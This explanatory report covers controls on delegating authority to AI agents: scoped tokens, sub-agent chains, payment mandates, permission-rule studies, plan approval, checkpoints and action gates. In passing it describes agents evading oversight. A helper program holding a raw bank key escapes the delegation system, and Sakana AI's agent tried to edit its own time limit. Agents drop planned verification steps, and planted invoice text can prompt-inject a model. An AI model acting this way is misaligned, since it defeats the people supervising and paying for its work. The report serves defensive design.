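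She shouldn't skip the last step. Yan tested a related kind of translation, in which a model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sorted them by consequence, such as spending or deleting. Simulated "never" rules based on this sorting failed to block 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4 per cent of those they should have allowed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for a typical set may be lower. A human reviewer will miss some errors too, and South and colleagues concede that long policies are hard to check.

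The manager then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and contains the scope, an expiry time and an address where anyone can check whether she has revoked it. The signature prevents tampering, since changing £1,000 to £10,000 would invalidate it. The token can also include a logging address, so an auditor can trace a payment in June back to the manager's decision in May.

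*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that how long an agent's authority lasts should depend on the stakes. It accepts standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in areas such as healthcare it would grant access only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. It also proposes that software automatically revoke an agent's tokens if its reputation score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. Revocation is useful because a manager can base an expiry date only on what she knows when she sets it.

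Under this scheme, users may have to sign in separately for every service the agent visits, and the identity provider can track where the agent goes. The scheme also depends on outside services to enforce the limits. If the bank accepts the token but ignores the £1,000 limit, the limit has no effect.

### Chains of agents

Agents can delegate too. The invoice agent might create a second agent to deal with timber suppliers while it handles the rest. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating authority should also transfer responsibility. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B has to check C's work and answer to A for it, even if C is at fault. A then checks B's own work and B's signed report on C.

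In their account, liability passes back up the chain of contracts, so A claims from B, and B seeks recourse from C. This works when each agent belongs to a different company, but when all the agents belong to the furniture maker, the furniture maker would only be claiming from itself.

People tend to follow an accepted authority's instructions within some range without examining them, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to do the same, so a small misunderstanding can also pass through several agents in a long chain unchallenged. They propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. For current agents, the first option makes sense only if a company agrees to cover that liability.

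The basic rule for authority in a chain is that a sub-agent's scope must be a subset of its parent's and must expire no later. If S is an agent's scope and T its expiry time, then for every delegation

S(child) ⊆ S(parent) and T(child) ≤ T(parent).

Since this holds at each link, authority can only stay the same or shrink along the chain, so the last of ten agents can't do anything the first couldn't. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose giving a sub-agent only the authority its part of the task requires. The table applies the rule to the furniture maker, whose finance manager delegates to the invoice agent on 1 June.

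| Limit | Invoice agent | Timber agent | Request to refuse from the timber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read invoices and make payments | Make payments | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Recipients | 40 suppliers on file | Three timber suppliers on file | Pay a new supplier |
| Largest payment | £1,000 | £600 | Pay £700 |
| Total payments | £12,000 | £3,000 | Pay £100 after spending £2,950 |
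| Expiry | 30 June, 6 p.m. | 12 June, 6 p.m. | Pay on 13 June |

When the invoice agent creates the timber agent, software must check each of the new agent's limits against the parent's. A delegation allowing £600 payments until 3 July would break the rule because of its end date, even though the amount is allowed.

The subset rule alone doesn't control totals. Suppose the invoice agent creates five sub-agents with £3,000 each. Each budget fits within £12,000, but together they come to £15,000. The system therefore has to cap the combined total of all the sub-agents' budgets and the invoice agent's own spending at £12,000. Once the timber agent has its £3,000, the invoice agent can spend or delegate only the other £9,000.

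Revoking an agent's authority must also revoke any authority that agent has delegated. If the manager withdraws the invoice agent's authority on 9 June, the timber agent's token still shows an expiry date of 12 June. A bank that checks only that token will keep paying for three days, so it must check the whole chain of delegation back to the manager.

To make authority easy to narrow, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens to which a holder can add restrictions. In their example, access to an online drive becomes read-only access to one folder. The invoice agent could likewise narrow its authority before passing it to the timber agent, without involving the manager. The invoice agent may still misjudge which agents to trust, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose limiting which permissions an agent may pass on and, if necessary, having a third party approve the transfer.

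Different organisations may describe the same permission differently. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its authority in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to the vendor names and total amounts in one dataset. The user or the project-management agent then approves this version, and the system logs it. If the project-management agent approves it, no person has checked that the structured version matches the plain-language description.

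### Sub-agents outside the delegation system

These rules bind only agents that go through the delegation system. Suppose the invoice agent can run code and has the bank's API key, a secret that lets software use the firm's account. On 5 June it starts a helper to get through the invoices faster and gives it the key. The helper has no token, so no software compares its scope with its parent's. The key is valid, so the bank will accept an £80,000 payment, even in July. Revoking the invoice agent's token has no effect on the helper. This can happen without bad intent, because splitting work among helper programs is normal. Tomašev and colleagues warn against passing raw keys or open sessions to sub-agents for this reason.

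*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can copy an agent at negligible cost, and lists spending beyond a budget and acting past an expiry date among the threats. If a copy of the invoice agent has both its token and its private signing key, the bank cannot tell which of the two made a payment. The bank can still refuse any payment over £1,000, and it can keep their combined spending within £12,000 if it counts all spending under the token together, whereas the helper with the raw key has neither limit.

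The firm can prevent the helper from escaping by keeping the key in the gate, where no agent can read it. The gate pays only when it receives a valid token. The firm can also restrict the agent's ability to start programs or reach the internet.

However, the furniture maker has little control over agents outside its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents under one organisation's control, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. The furniture maker can ban unregistered agents from its own systems, but it can't stop a supplier's agent from passing work to an unknown one. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to an identifiable legal person and having organisations admit only registered agents. Unregistered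 agents would still exist, but fewer organisations would deal with them.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies some of these ideas to shopping. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, and said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Under AP2, an agent is authorized to buy something through a mandate, a digitally signed record that reveals any tampering.

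The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a linked payment mandate for the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. Both mandates have an open stage, which sets the limits on a future purchase, and a closed stage, which begins once the checkout is final. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a closed mandate records authorisation for a specific amount.

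Suppose the finance manager will be away and wants 40 litres of varnish by Friday for no more than £900. She signs open mandates with those limits. According to the payments company Eco, an open mandate must also contain the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent, and should have the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. The agent finds the varnish for £840 and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The verifying parties then check the closed mandates against every limit in the open ones. A checkout price of £950 would have failed this check.

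When the manager is present, she can authorise the finished checkout herself, which is prior approval of a specific purchase. When she is away, the open mandate works as a very narrow standing rule. She gives authority before the purchase in both cases, but she has seen the final price only when she authorises the checkout herself.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can incorporate AP2, explains that there are two mandates because one protects the business and the other protects the funds. Under UCP, the seller signs the checkout terms, and the buyer's platform then signs a record that includes the seller's signature. This makes it hard for either side to claim later that the price was different.

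A mandate caps what the principal can lose, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 cannot check the quality of the work, hold money until delivery or reverse a payment. If the varnish is the wrong colour, the mandate proves only what the firm agreed to buy. The first version of AP2 mainly supports cards, and bank transfers are still on its roadmap, so it suits an online order better than the furniture maker's monthly invoices.

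AP2 was in early pilots in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's guide to the protocol. Adoption may grow, since the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on common standards for agent payments. That work draws on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system for keeping a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that users have authorised.

### The normative agenda

A payment limit leaves many choices open. Suppose ten invoices are due and the account has enough money for six. All ten payments are within the agent's scope, and the token doesn't specify which suppliers should wait. An experienced clerk would have learned from colleagues that the small sawmill needs its money by Friday. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent gets no such training on the job, so its principal has to write down reasons that a human employee would absorb. They call the resulting rules, constraints,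 values and escalation conditions a normative agenda.

The invoice agent's agenda might begin with the purpose of paying suppliers on time and taking early-payment discounts where possible. It would then set boundaries, such as the £1,000 limit, and include values and commitments, such as not making small suppliers wait when cash is short. It would also list when the agent should ask a person, such as when bank details change or an invoice is far above the supplier's usual amount.

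Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include reasons, because a reason that usually applies can be outweighed by another. Their secretary agent might normally decline unsolicited media requests, but the right answer changes if the request comes from a long-standing collaborator who also writes as a journalist. They doubt that anyone could list every exception beforehand. Many of the reasons come from the duties of the principal's roles, which can conflict, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a report to a funder is due. The agenda has to settle such conflicts or instruct the agent to ask.

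The first draft of an agenda will have gaps, so the principal lets the agent work under it, inspects what happened and revises it. She can try a draft in simulated runs before using it for real. Inspection can reveal unwritten commitments, like the researcher's to her students, cases where the agent had to choose between two reasons the principal hadn't ranked, and objections from people the agent's work affected. If the furniture maker's June records show that the agent kept paying big suppliers first to collect discounts, the manager can decide in July how to weigh discounts against small suppliers' cash flow. The principal can make routine checks every working day and look for patterns over longer periods.

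When something goes wrong, it helps to know at which stage, because a better-written agenda only fixes the problem if the manager left out a commitment. The software may instead have garbled the commitment, the agent may have failed to follow it, or nobody may have read the records.

The proposal places heavy demands on the software, which must preserve the reasons behind the rules, produce records that a person can read, and put revisions into effect quickly. Baum and colleagues give a philosophical account and do not test the method. They also leave out cases in which several agents work together, so the method would have to be extended to cover a chain like the timber agent's.

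This also conflicts with the view of South and colleagues, who don't think a model's reading of plain language is reliable enough to enforce limits on its own. Baum and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models handle tidy ethical examples well but have trouble spotting what matters morally in messy situations. It seems sensible to put everything that software can check, such as amounts, recipients and dates, into the credential, and to use the rest of the agenda to guide choices within those limits. If the agent then misreads the passage about small suppliers, it makes the wrong supplier wait a week, but it still can't pay £80,000.

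### What happens when people write the rules

All of this assumes that principals will commit in advance, but most of the people who wrote rules in Yan's August 2026 experiment did not. Yan recruited US residents online, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed 113 participants after removing submissions that failed preset criteria. All of them supervised the same simulated day, which consisted of email, a trip to the airport and an evening wrap-up. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and the other seven were overreach.

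Each participant used one of three permission designs. In one, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, 44 people had an automated reviewer, a model that had allowed eight actions in advance and sent the user ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four categories of action, such as spending and deleting. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

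After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than those who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their gap from the automated-reviewer group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

Participants wrote 114 "ask" rules but only 16 "never" and ten "allow" rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 instances of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Participants therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design. The table shows what share of the participants asked about each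 action approved it.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
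| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Selection could explain part of this difference. People who had written "never" for private information got no prompts about private messages, so the people who did get them were more open to saying yes. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because 60 per cent of all overreaching actions ran under standing rules, even counting those the rules blocked automatically, compared with 40 per cent when people approved every action. Yan's data don't show what caused the rest of the gap. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

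"Ask" is a reasonable choice when a category is too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. But every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing necessary. Still, 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know what would come up, chose "ask" for it. Participants also often departed from their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to the same action beforehand but had written an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the participant then approved the action.

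Random assignment didn't hold for the whole study. After the first round of recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the standing-rule group, to bring its size closer to the others, so any differences in the later recruits could have affected the result. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 first-round participants, the gap was 25.0 points, so later recruitment doesn't seem to have created the effect. However, only 16 of those participants had written rules, and the interval was wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

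It is unclear how far the finding applies to real delegation, because nobody's money or messages were at risk and participants spent only about 11 minutes on the whole study. The researcher defined overreach by the assigned task, so someone who approved the $12 insurance may have wanted it. Four broad categories are also a crude way to delegate. A finance manager who can limit payments by supplier, amount and date might find it easier to decide cases in advance.

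Yan suggests letting people build narrower rules from experience. If someone keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could offer a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for anyone new. Before a user chooses "ask", it could also show examples of actions that would need approval and estimate how often they would occur. The furniture maker's manager might start with "ask" for all payments and, after approving ten to the same timber supplier, accept a rule allowing payments to that supplier, with a limit and an expiry date.

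## Approving a plan and placing checkpoints

Approving a plan requires less guessing about which cases will come up than writing a standing rule does, because the agent has already looked into the task and written down its proposed steps. The principal edits, rejects or approves the plan, and the agent starts making changes only after approval. A checkpoint is a planned pause later in the task, when a person checks the work so far.

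### How plan approval works

Several coding agents have a plan mode. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. In most sessions, the software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan in a text editor, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what should change.

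A user can approve a plan in two main ways, either by letting the agent continue under an automated reviewer or by requiring their own approval for each edit. The choice therefore settles both what the agent will do and how closely a person will supervise it.

Approving a plan and placing checkpoints are separate decisions, and neither gives the agent new authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, allows a plan to be executed only once decisions about policy and authority are attached to it. Suppose the furniture maker's agent proposes to match June's invoices to orders, pay those that match and email suppliers about the rest, and the manager approves. If one matching invoice is for £1,400, the agent still has no authority to pay it, because her approval did not raise its £1,000 limit. Automatic approval of individual actions doesn't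 necessarily cover the plan either. In xAI's coding tool, a user who has turned it on can still review the plan.

### Whether the agent keeps to the plan

Nothing stops an agent from departing from a plan that exists only as text in the model's input, just as nothing enforced Summer Yue's instruction to wait. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The paper scores how many of these phases occurred, whether they came in the right order and whether the agent added others. An agent that read some files, patched the code and submitted it would get half marks for coverage because it skipped reproduction and validation.

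Devstral-small usually followed the plan's phases in order but added work outside the plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Repeating the plan to the agents every five steps reduced these departures and helped them fix more bugs. The models were fairly weak by current standards, and the plan was a generic instruction that no user had reviewed.

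In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested newer models on plans that people had reviewed. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, a tool that lays out a plan's assumptions, decisions and completion tests for comment. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised. The researchers traced 51 commitments that the developers had added during review, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. The agents followed 31 of 33 commitments in the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones.

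Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped from the ordinary plans concerned tests, final verification or delivering the work in small increments, all of which would have helped a person find mistakes. All 32 versions passed the researchers' own tests, including one without the planned web and mobile changes, so those tests did not reveal the omissions. The two sets of commitments differed in kind, so the gap can't be attributed to Waypoint alone. Waypoint also told the agent to record evidence for each completion test, which probably helped.

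Software that checks an agent's actions before they run can hold it to its plan more firmly. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call in this way. In its strict mode, the monitor permits only the transitions in the plan whose conditions hold. If an agent strays from a fully verified plan, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent can consult a list of the intended next steps. If a tool returns a result that violates the tool's specification, the run stops, because the verification of the plan relied on that specification. This suits a plan such as "pay these twelve invoices", which software can compare with each tool call, but a commitment to keep the code simple would be much harder to enforce.

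### What a plan cannot show

Strict enforcement can also block justified departures from the plan. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users cannot specify every permission before a task starts, because new sub-goals emerge during the work, outside conditions change, and the agent has to replan.

An agent can plan only from the information it has found. One of ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another mentioned constraints that existed only "in someone's head". Readers of a polished plan can't easily tell which premises the agent checked and which it guessed. Waypoint therefore labels each important assumption as something the agent saw in the code, a claim from a named outside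 source, something it will test during the work, or an assertion with no support.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) adds a review of ambiguities before the plan runs. If a consequential choice is still open, the agent has to ask about it before doing any work that depends on the answer. Both methods help with gaps the agent can recognise, but are unlikely to help when it doesn't know that a relevant wiki page exists.

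#### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

Suppose the manager approves a plan on Monday to pay twelve invoices. On Tuesday the agent discovers that two are copies of the same bill, one supplier has changed its bank account, and the firm has opened a dispute with another. The agent has to revise the plan, but does the manager have to approve it again?

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and the supplier is then added to a blocklist. The request is unchanged, but its approval is now stale, meaning it was given for circumstances that have since changed. The paper's software, EffectMatch, ties each approval to its source, the current state of the task and the version of the plan, and lets the agent use it only once. A change to the target, value, plan or state cancels the approval.

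It is hard to decide which changes should require renewed approval. If every new fact cancels every approval, the manager is back to answering prompts all day. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* states only that changes after authorisation may require a fresh evaluation. Felder and colleagues want renewed approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change.

A reasonable rule is for the agent to ask again when a change widens what it will do or undermines something the person relied on. Dropping the duplicate bill does neither, so the agent can proceed. The new bank account and the dispute both need the manager's approval. Where possible, software outside the agent should compare the old and new plans, at least for amounts and recipients, because an agent that judges its own changes to be minor is in effect approving its own plan.

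*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* also includes a review of material adjustments, but at the end of the agent's response. By then the agent may have carried out the adjusted steps, so this review cannot replace fresh approval.

### How closely people review plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Another Anthropic post says users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, which would put rejections nearer 7 per cent, still far below the rate for plans. Anthropic infers from the difference that users scrutinise plans more. This may be right, since a plan arrives once and permission prompts can arrive by the dozen, but the gap could exist even if users read both with equal care.

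A plan gives people more to disagree with than a permission request does. A developer might reject a safe plan because it adds a new component where extending an old one would do. A request to run the tests gives them much less to object to, and Anthropic thinks most permission requests are for safe, routine commands. People also tend to ask for plans when a task is large or uncertain, so those plans are more likely to need changes.

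Users can also reject a plan they mostly like. Someone who wants to change one step out of ten can choose "No, keep planning", and Anthropic may well count this as a rejection. One task can then produce several rejections before an approval, so a rejection rate of 39 per cent, or about 64 rejections for every 100 approvals, is possible even if every task eventually goes ahead. The rate also varies between products. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of HULA, another system for software development, in which engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans it successfully generated.

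Interviews with ten practitioners suggest that many people read plans quickly. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or meant to inspect the result. This can be sensible, as when one practitioner spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another, however, skipped a section that would have saved half an hour during deployment.

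#### Whether review improves the result

In a test of *SPOQ* (2026), a system that coordinates several coding agents, human review during planning raised the share of software tests passed from 96.5 to 99.75 per cent. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) found more mixed results among 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Participants could repair imperfect plans, but in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. Plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

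*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that richer editing tools, including help from a language model, made editing feel easier but did not improve the final plan. Users still had to work out whether each change fitted the rest of the plan.

Users reviewed more actively with Waypoint than with ordinary plan mode. They made 83 separate requests or comments, compared with 54, and spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.2. They also became more willing to let the agent run on its own. Their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools, though with sixteen people and three questions, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, their willingness to delegate more is poor evidence that they understood more.

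### Where to put the checks

Reviewing a plan, however carefully, cannot show whether the agent will carry out each step correctly, so someone also has to check the work itself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the commercial agents it examined leave this check to the end. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, and seven disliked checking only at the end. But checking every step can take as long as doing the job oneself.

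The participants usually dealt with mistakes in the same way. They checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the steps in order until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. Checking late leaves more steps to search and redo, but checking early takes time even when nothing is wrong.

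Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. The table gives the symbols in a slightly shortened notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of steps in the task |
| i | The last step a person has verified, or 0 at the start |
| j | The step after which the next check comes |
| m | The first wrong step, if there is one |
| p(m) | The probability that the agent gets step m right when all earlier steps are right |
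| C(j) | The time to confirm whether the work is right after step j |
| D(m) | The time to inspect step m while looking for an error |
| F(m) | The time to tell the agent how to fix step m |
| R(m) | The time the agent needs to redo step m |
| A(i, j) | The probability that steps i+1 to j are all right, which is p(i+1) × … × p(j) |
| E(i, m) | The probability that m is the first wrong step after i, which is p(i+1) × … × p(m−1) × (1 − p(m)) |
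| T(i, j) | The expected time from verified step i to the end of the task if the next check comes after step j |
| V(i) | The smallest value of T(i, j) over every possible j; V(N) = 0 |

The formula is

T(i, j) = C(j) + A(i, j) · V(j) + Σ E(i, m) · [D(i+1) + … + D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + … + R(j) + V(m−1)],

where Σ means adding up the terms for every m from i+1 to j. The user always pays for the check, C(j). If everything is right, the work continues from step j, which takes V(j) on average. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the fix, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the last step known to be right is m−1. The agent's first run through the steps is left out, because it takes the same time wherever the checks fall.

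The formula is recursive because the time remaining from one point depends on the time remaining from later points. A dynamic program solves it by working backwards from the end, where no time remains. It finds the best next check from step N−1, uses that result for step N−2, and so on to the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the program evaluates only 136 pairs of i and j.

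#### Two steps by hand

Suppose the invoice agent matches invoices to orders and then draws up a list of payments, but does not make them yet. It gets the first step right half the time and the second 80 per cent of the time. Each confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one minute. We can leave out the time for explaining fixes, because every error needs fixing whichever schedule the manager uses.

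If step 1 is already verified, the only possible check comes after step 2, so V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)). V(1) appears on both sides because a mistake in step 2 sends the agent back to the point where only step 1 is verified. Solving gives V(1) = 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 minutes.

From the start, the manager can check after step 1 or wait. If she checks after step 1,

T(0, 1) = 1 + 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + T(0, 1)), which gives 5.75 minutes.

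If she waits until step 2, an error in step 1 costs one inspection and two redone steps, and an error only in step 2 costs two inspections and one redone step. So

T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + T(0, 2)) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), which gives 5.95 minutes.

The early check is narrowly worthwhile. If the agent got the first step right 80 per cent of the time too, the same calculation would give 3.50 minutes with the early check and 2.95 without it, so the manager should wait. The two schedules break even when the first step succeeds about 56 per cent of the time.

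#### Five steps

Zhou and colleagues give an example with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation, inspection and redone step again takes one unit of time. The table shows the backward calculation, leaving out the time for explaining fixes.

| Steps already verified | Best place for the next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
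| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 only | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The user should therefore check after steps 2 and 5, which takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. This schedule checks the two unreliable steps together, then the three more reliable ones. If the first check finds that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, the next check should come after step 3 instead.

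### The experiment

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did similar tasks both with checks placed by the model and with only a check at the end. The simulation held the agent's speed and mistakes constant, and the mistakes came from failures of real agents.

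The model's checks cut average completion time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds.

| Domain | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Cut in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Intermediate checks saved time mainly when the error came early. They cut the time taken by about 29 per cent for early errors and about 2 per cent for errors in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent for late ones. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

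The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The rates also reflect agents that completed roughly 30 per cent of multi-step benchmark tasks, and current agents do much better.

The exact placement of checks may not matter much. In simulations of the three domains, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than random placement at the best frequency. Every step in these tasks was equally reliable, so most of the gain came from choosing about the right number of checks. Placement should matter more when some steps are less reliable than others. In a simulated image-editing task with a cluster of error-prone steps, the model's schedule had more checks in that cluster.

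The model also relies on people to notice mistakes, because it treats all earlier steps as correct once a user confirms a step. But participants in the first study missed an error in five of 40 trials, and testers in a later Anthropic experiment missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. Each missed error makes a check less valuable than the formula implies.

### Steps that nobody can redo

The formula minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo any mistake. It can count a badly cropped image as ten seconds of lost time, but it has no term for money sent to a fraudster. A check after the payment would come too late, even if that schedule were the fastest on average.

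The seriousness of possible errors matters more in placing checkpoints as agents improve. In a 16-step simulation with 99 per cent reliability per step, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had only one check, at the end. About one run in seven would still contain an error. That error rate is acceptable for editing images, but not if the error might be a payment to the wrong account.

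The researchers suggest adding money and risk to the costs, and requiring checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. A principal can already require such a checkpoint by fixing one immediately before the irreversible step and letting the program place the others. The invoice agent's matching and listing can follow the fastest schedule, but the manager must see the finished list before any money leaves the account, so that the agent can still redo it if she finds a mistake.

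## Checking each action before it runs

After the manager approves the payment list, the agent still has to request each payment. A request may differ from the line she read, or something may have changed by the time it arrives. The gate can catch both problems because it handles every tool call after the model requests it and before it runs.

### The reference monitor

Half a century ago, security engineers worked out what such a gate needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user might write a program to read files above their clearance. As a defence, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

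A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that a Honeywell system of the time met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't do the monitor's job instead, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

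Controls on agents can fail in the same ways. Sakana AI's research agent could try to edit its own time limit, so the limit wasn't tamper-proof. A helper program that holds a raw bank key bypasses the gate. Nobody can test a large language model completely, so a model that judges tool calls isn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. It may still help with cases that fixed rules leave open.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One is complete mediation, which means checking every access for authority. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

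Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is "fail-safe defaults", which means the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in.

The argument for refusal by default is that people are more likely to notice mistakes. Suppose the furniture maker's manager accidentally leaves a supplier off a list. If the list names suppliers the agent may pay, the payment fails and the supplier soon complains. If it names suppliers the agent must not pay, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

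Smith judged that complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive" in practice, although other principles from the same list had become routine.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

A developer could instead write the rules into the model's input and rely on the model to apply them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry framework, A2AS, that works mainly this way. A2AS's developers warn that a model may misread the rules or follow only some of them. Summer Yue's instruction to wait had the same weakness.

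An attacker can make the problem worse through prompt injection, which means planting text in a document, such as an invoice, so that the model treats it as an instruction. If one model both reads the invoice and decides whether to pay it, the planted text can corrupt both the request and the decision. A gate that receives only the amount, the recipient and the account isn't exposed to the planted text. The agent may still request a payment to the attacker, but the gate will find that the account isn't on file. Joshi and colleagues compare this to an operating system, which can't prevent someone from being tricked into running a malicious program but can limit what the program does.

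Claude Code draws the same line. According to Anthropic, its permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

A gate also has to check each call. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on agents in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to Joshi and colleagues, the guidance recommends applying policy at every invocation instead of only at startup.

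### The steps at the gate

Gates differ in detail, but the general algorithm has six steps:

1. Put the proposed action in a standard form.
2. Apply the prohibitions, and refuse the action if any of them matches.
3. Apply the permissions, and go to step 5 if one of them matches.
4. Send anything left over to a reviewer, who approves or refuses it.
5. Execute exactly the action that passed.
6. Record the action, the decision and the version of the rules that produced it. The gate records refusals too.

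The standard form matters because a model can phrase one action in many ways. Fatmi gives the example of a plain sentence asking to deploy a payments service to production, a tool call named "deploy" and another named "release". Faramesh, the software Fatmi's paper describes, converts all three into one record with the same operation, resource and environment. Without this step, a rule against "deploy" would miss "release". A synonym missing from the list of equivalents could still get past a prohibition, but under refusal by default it would be refused because it would match no permission.

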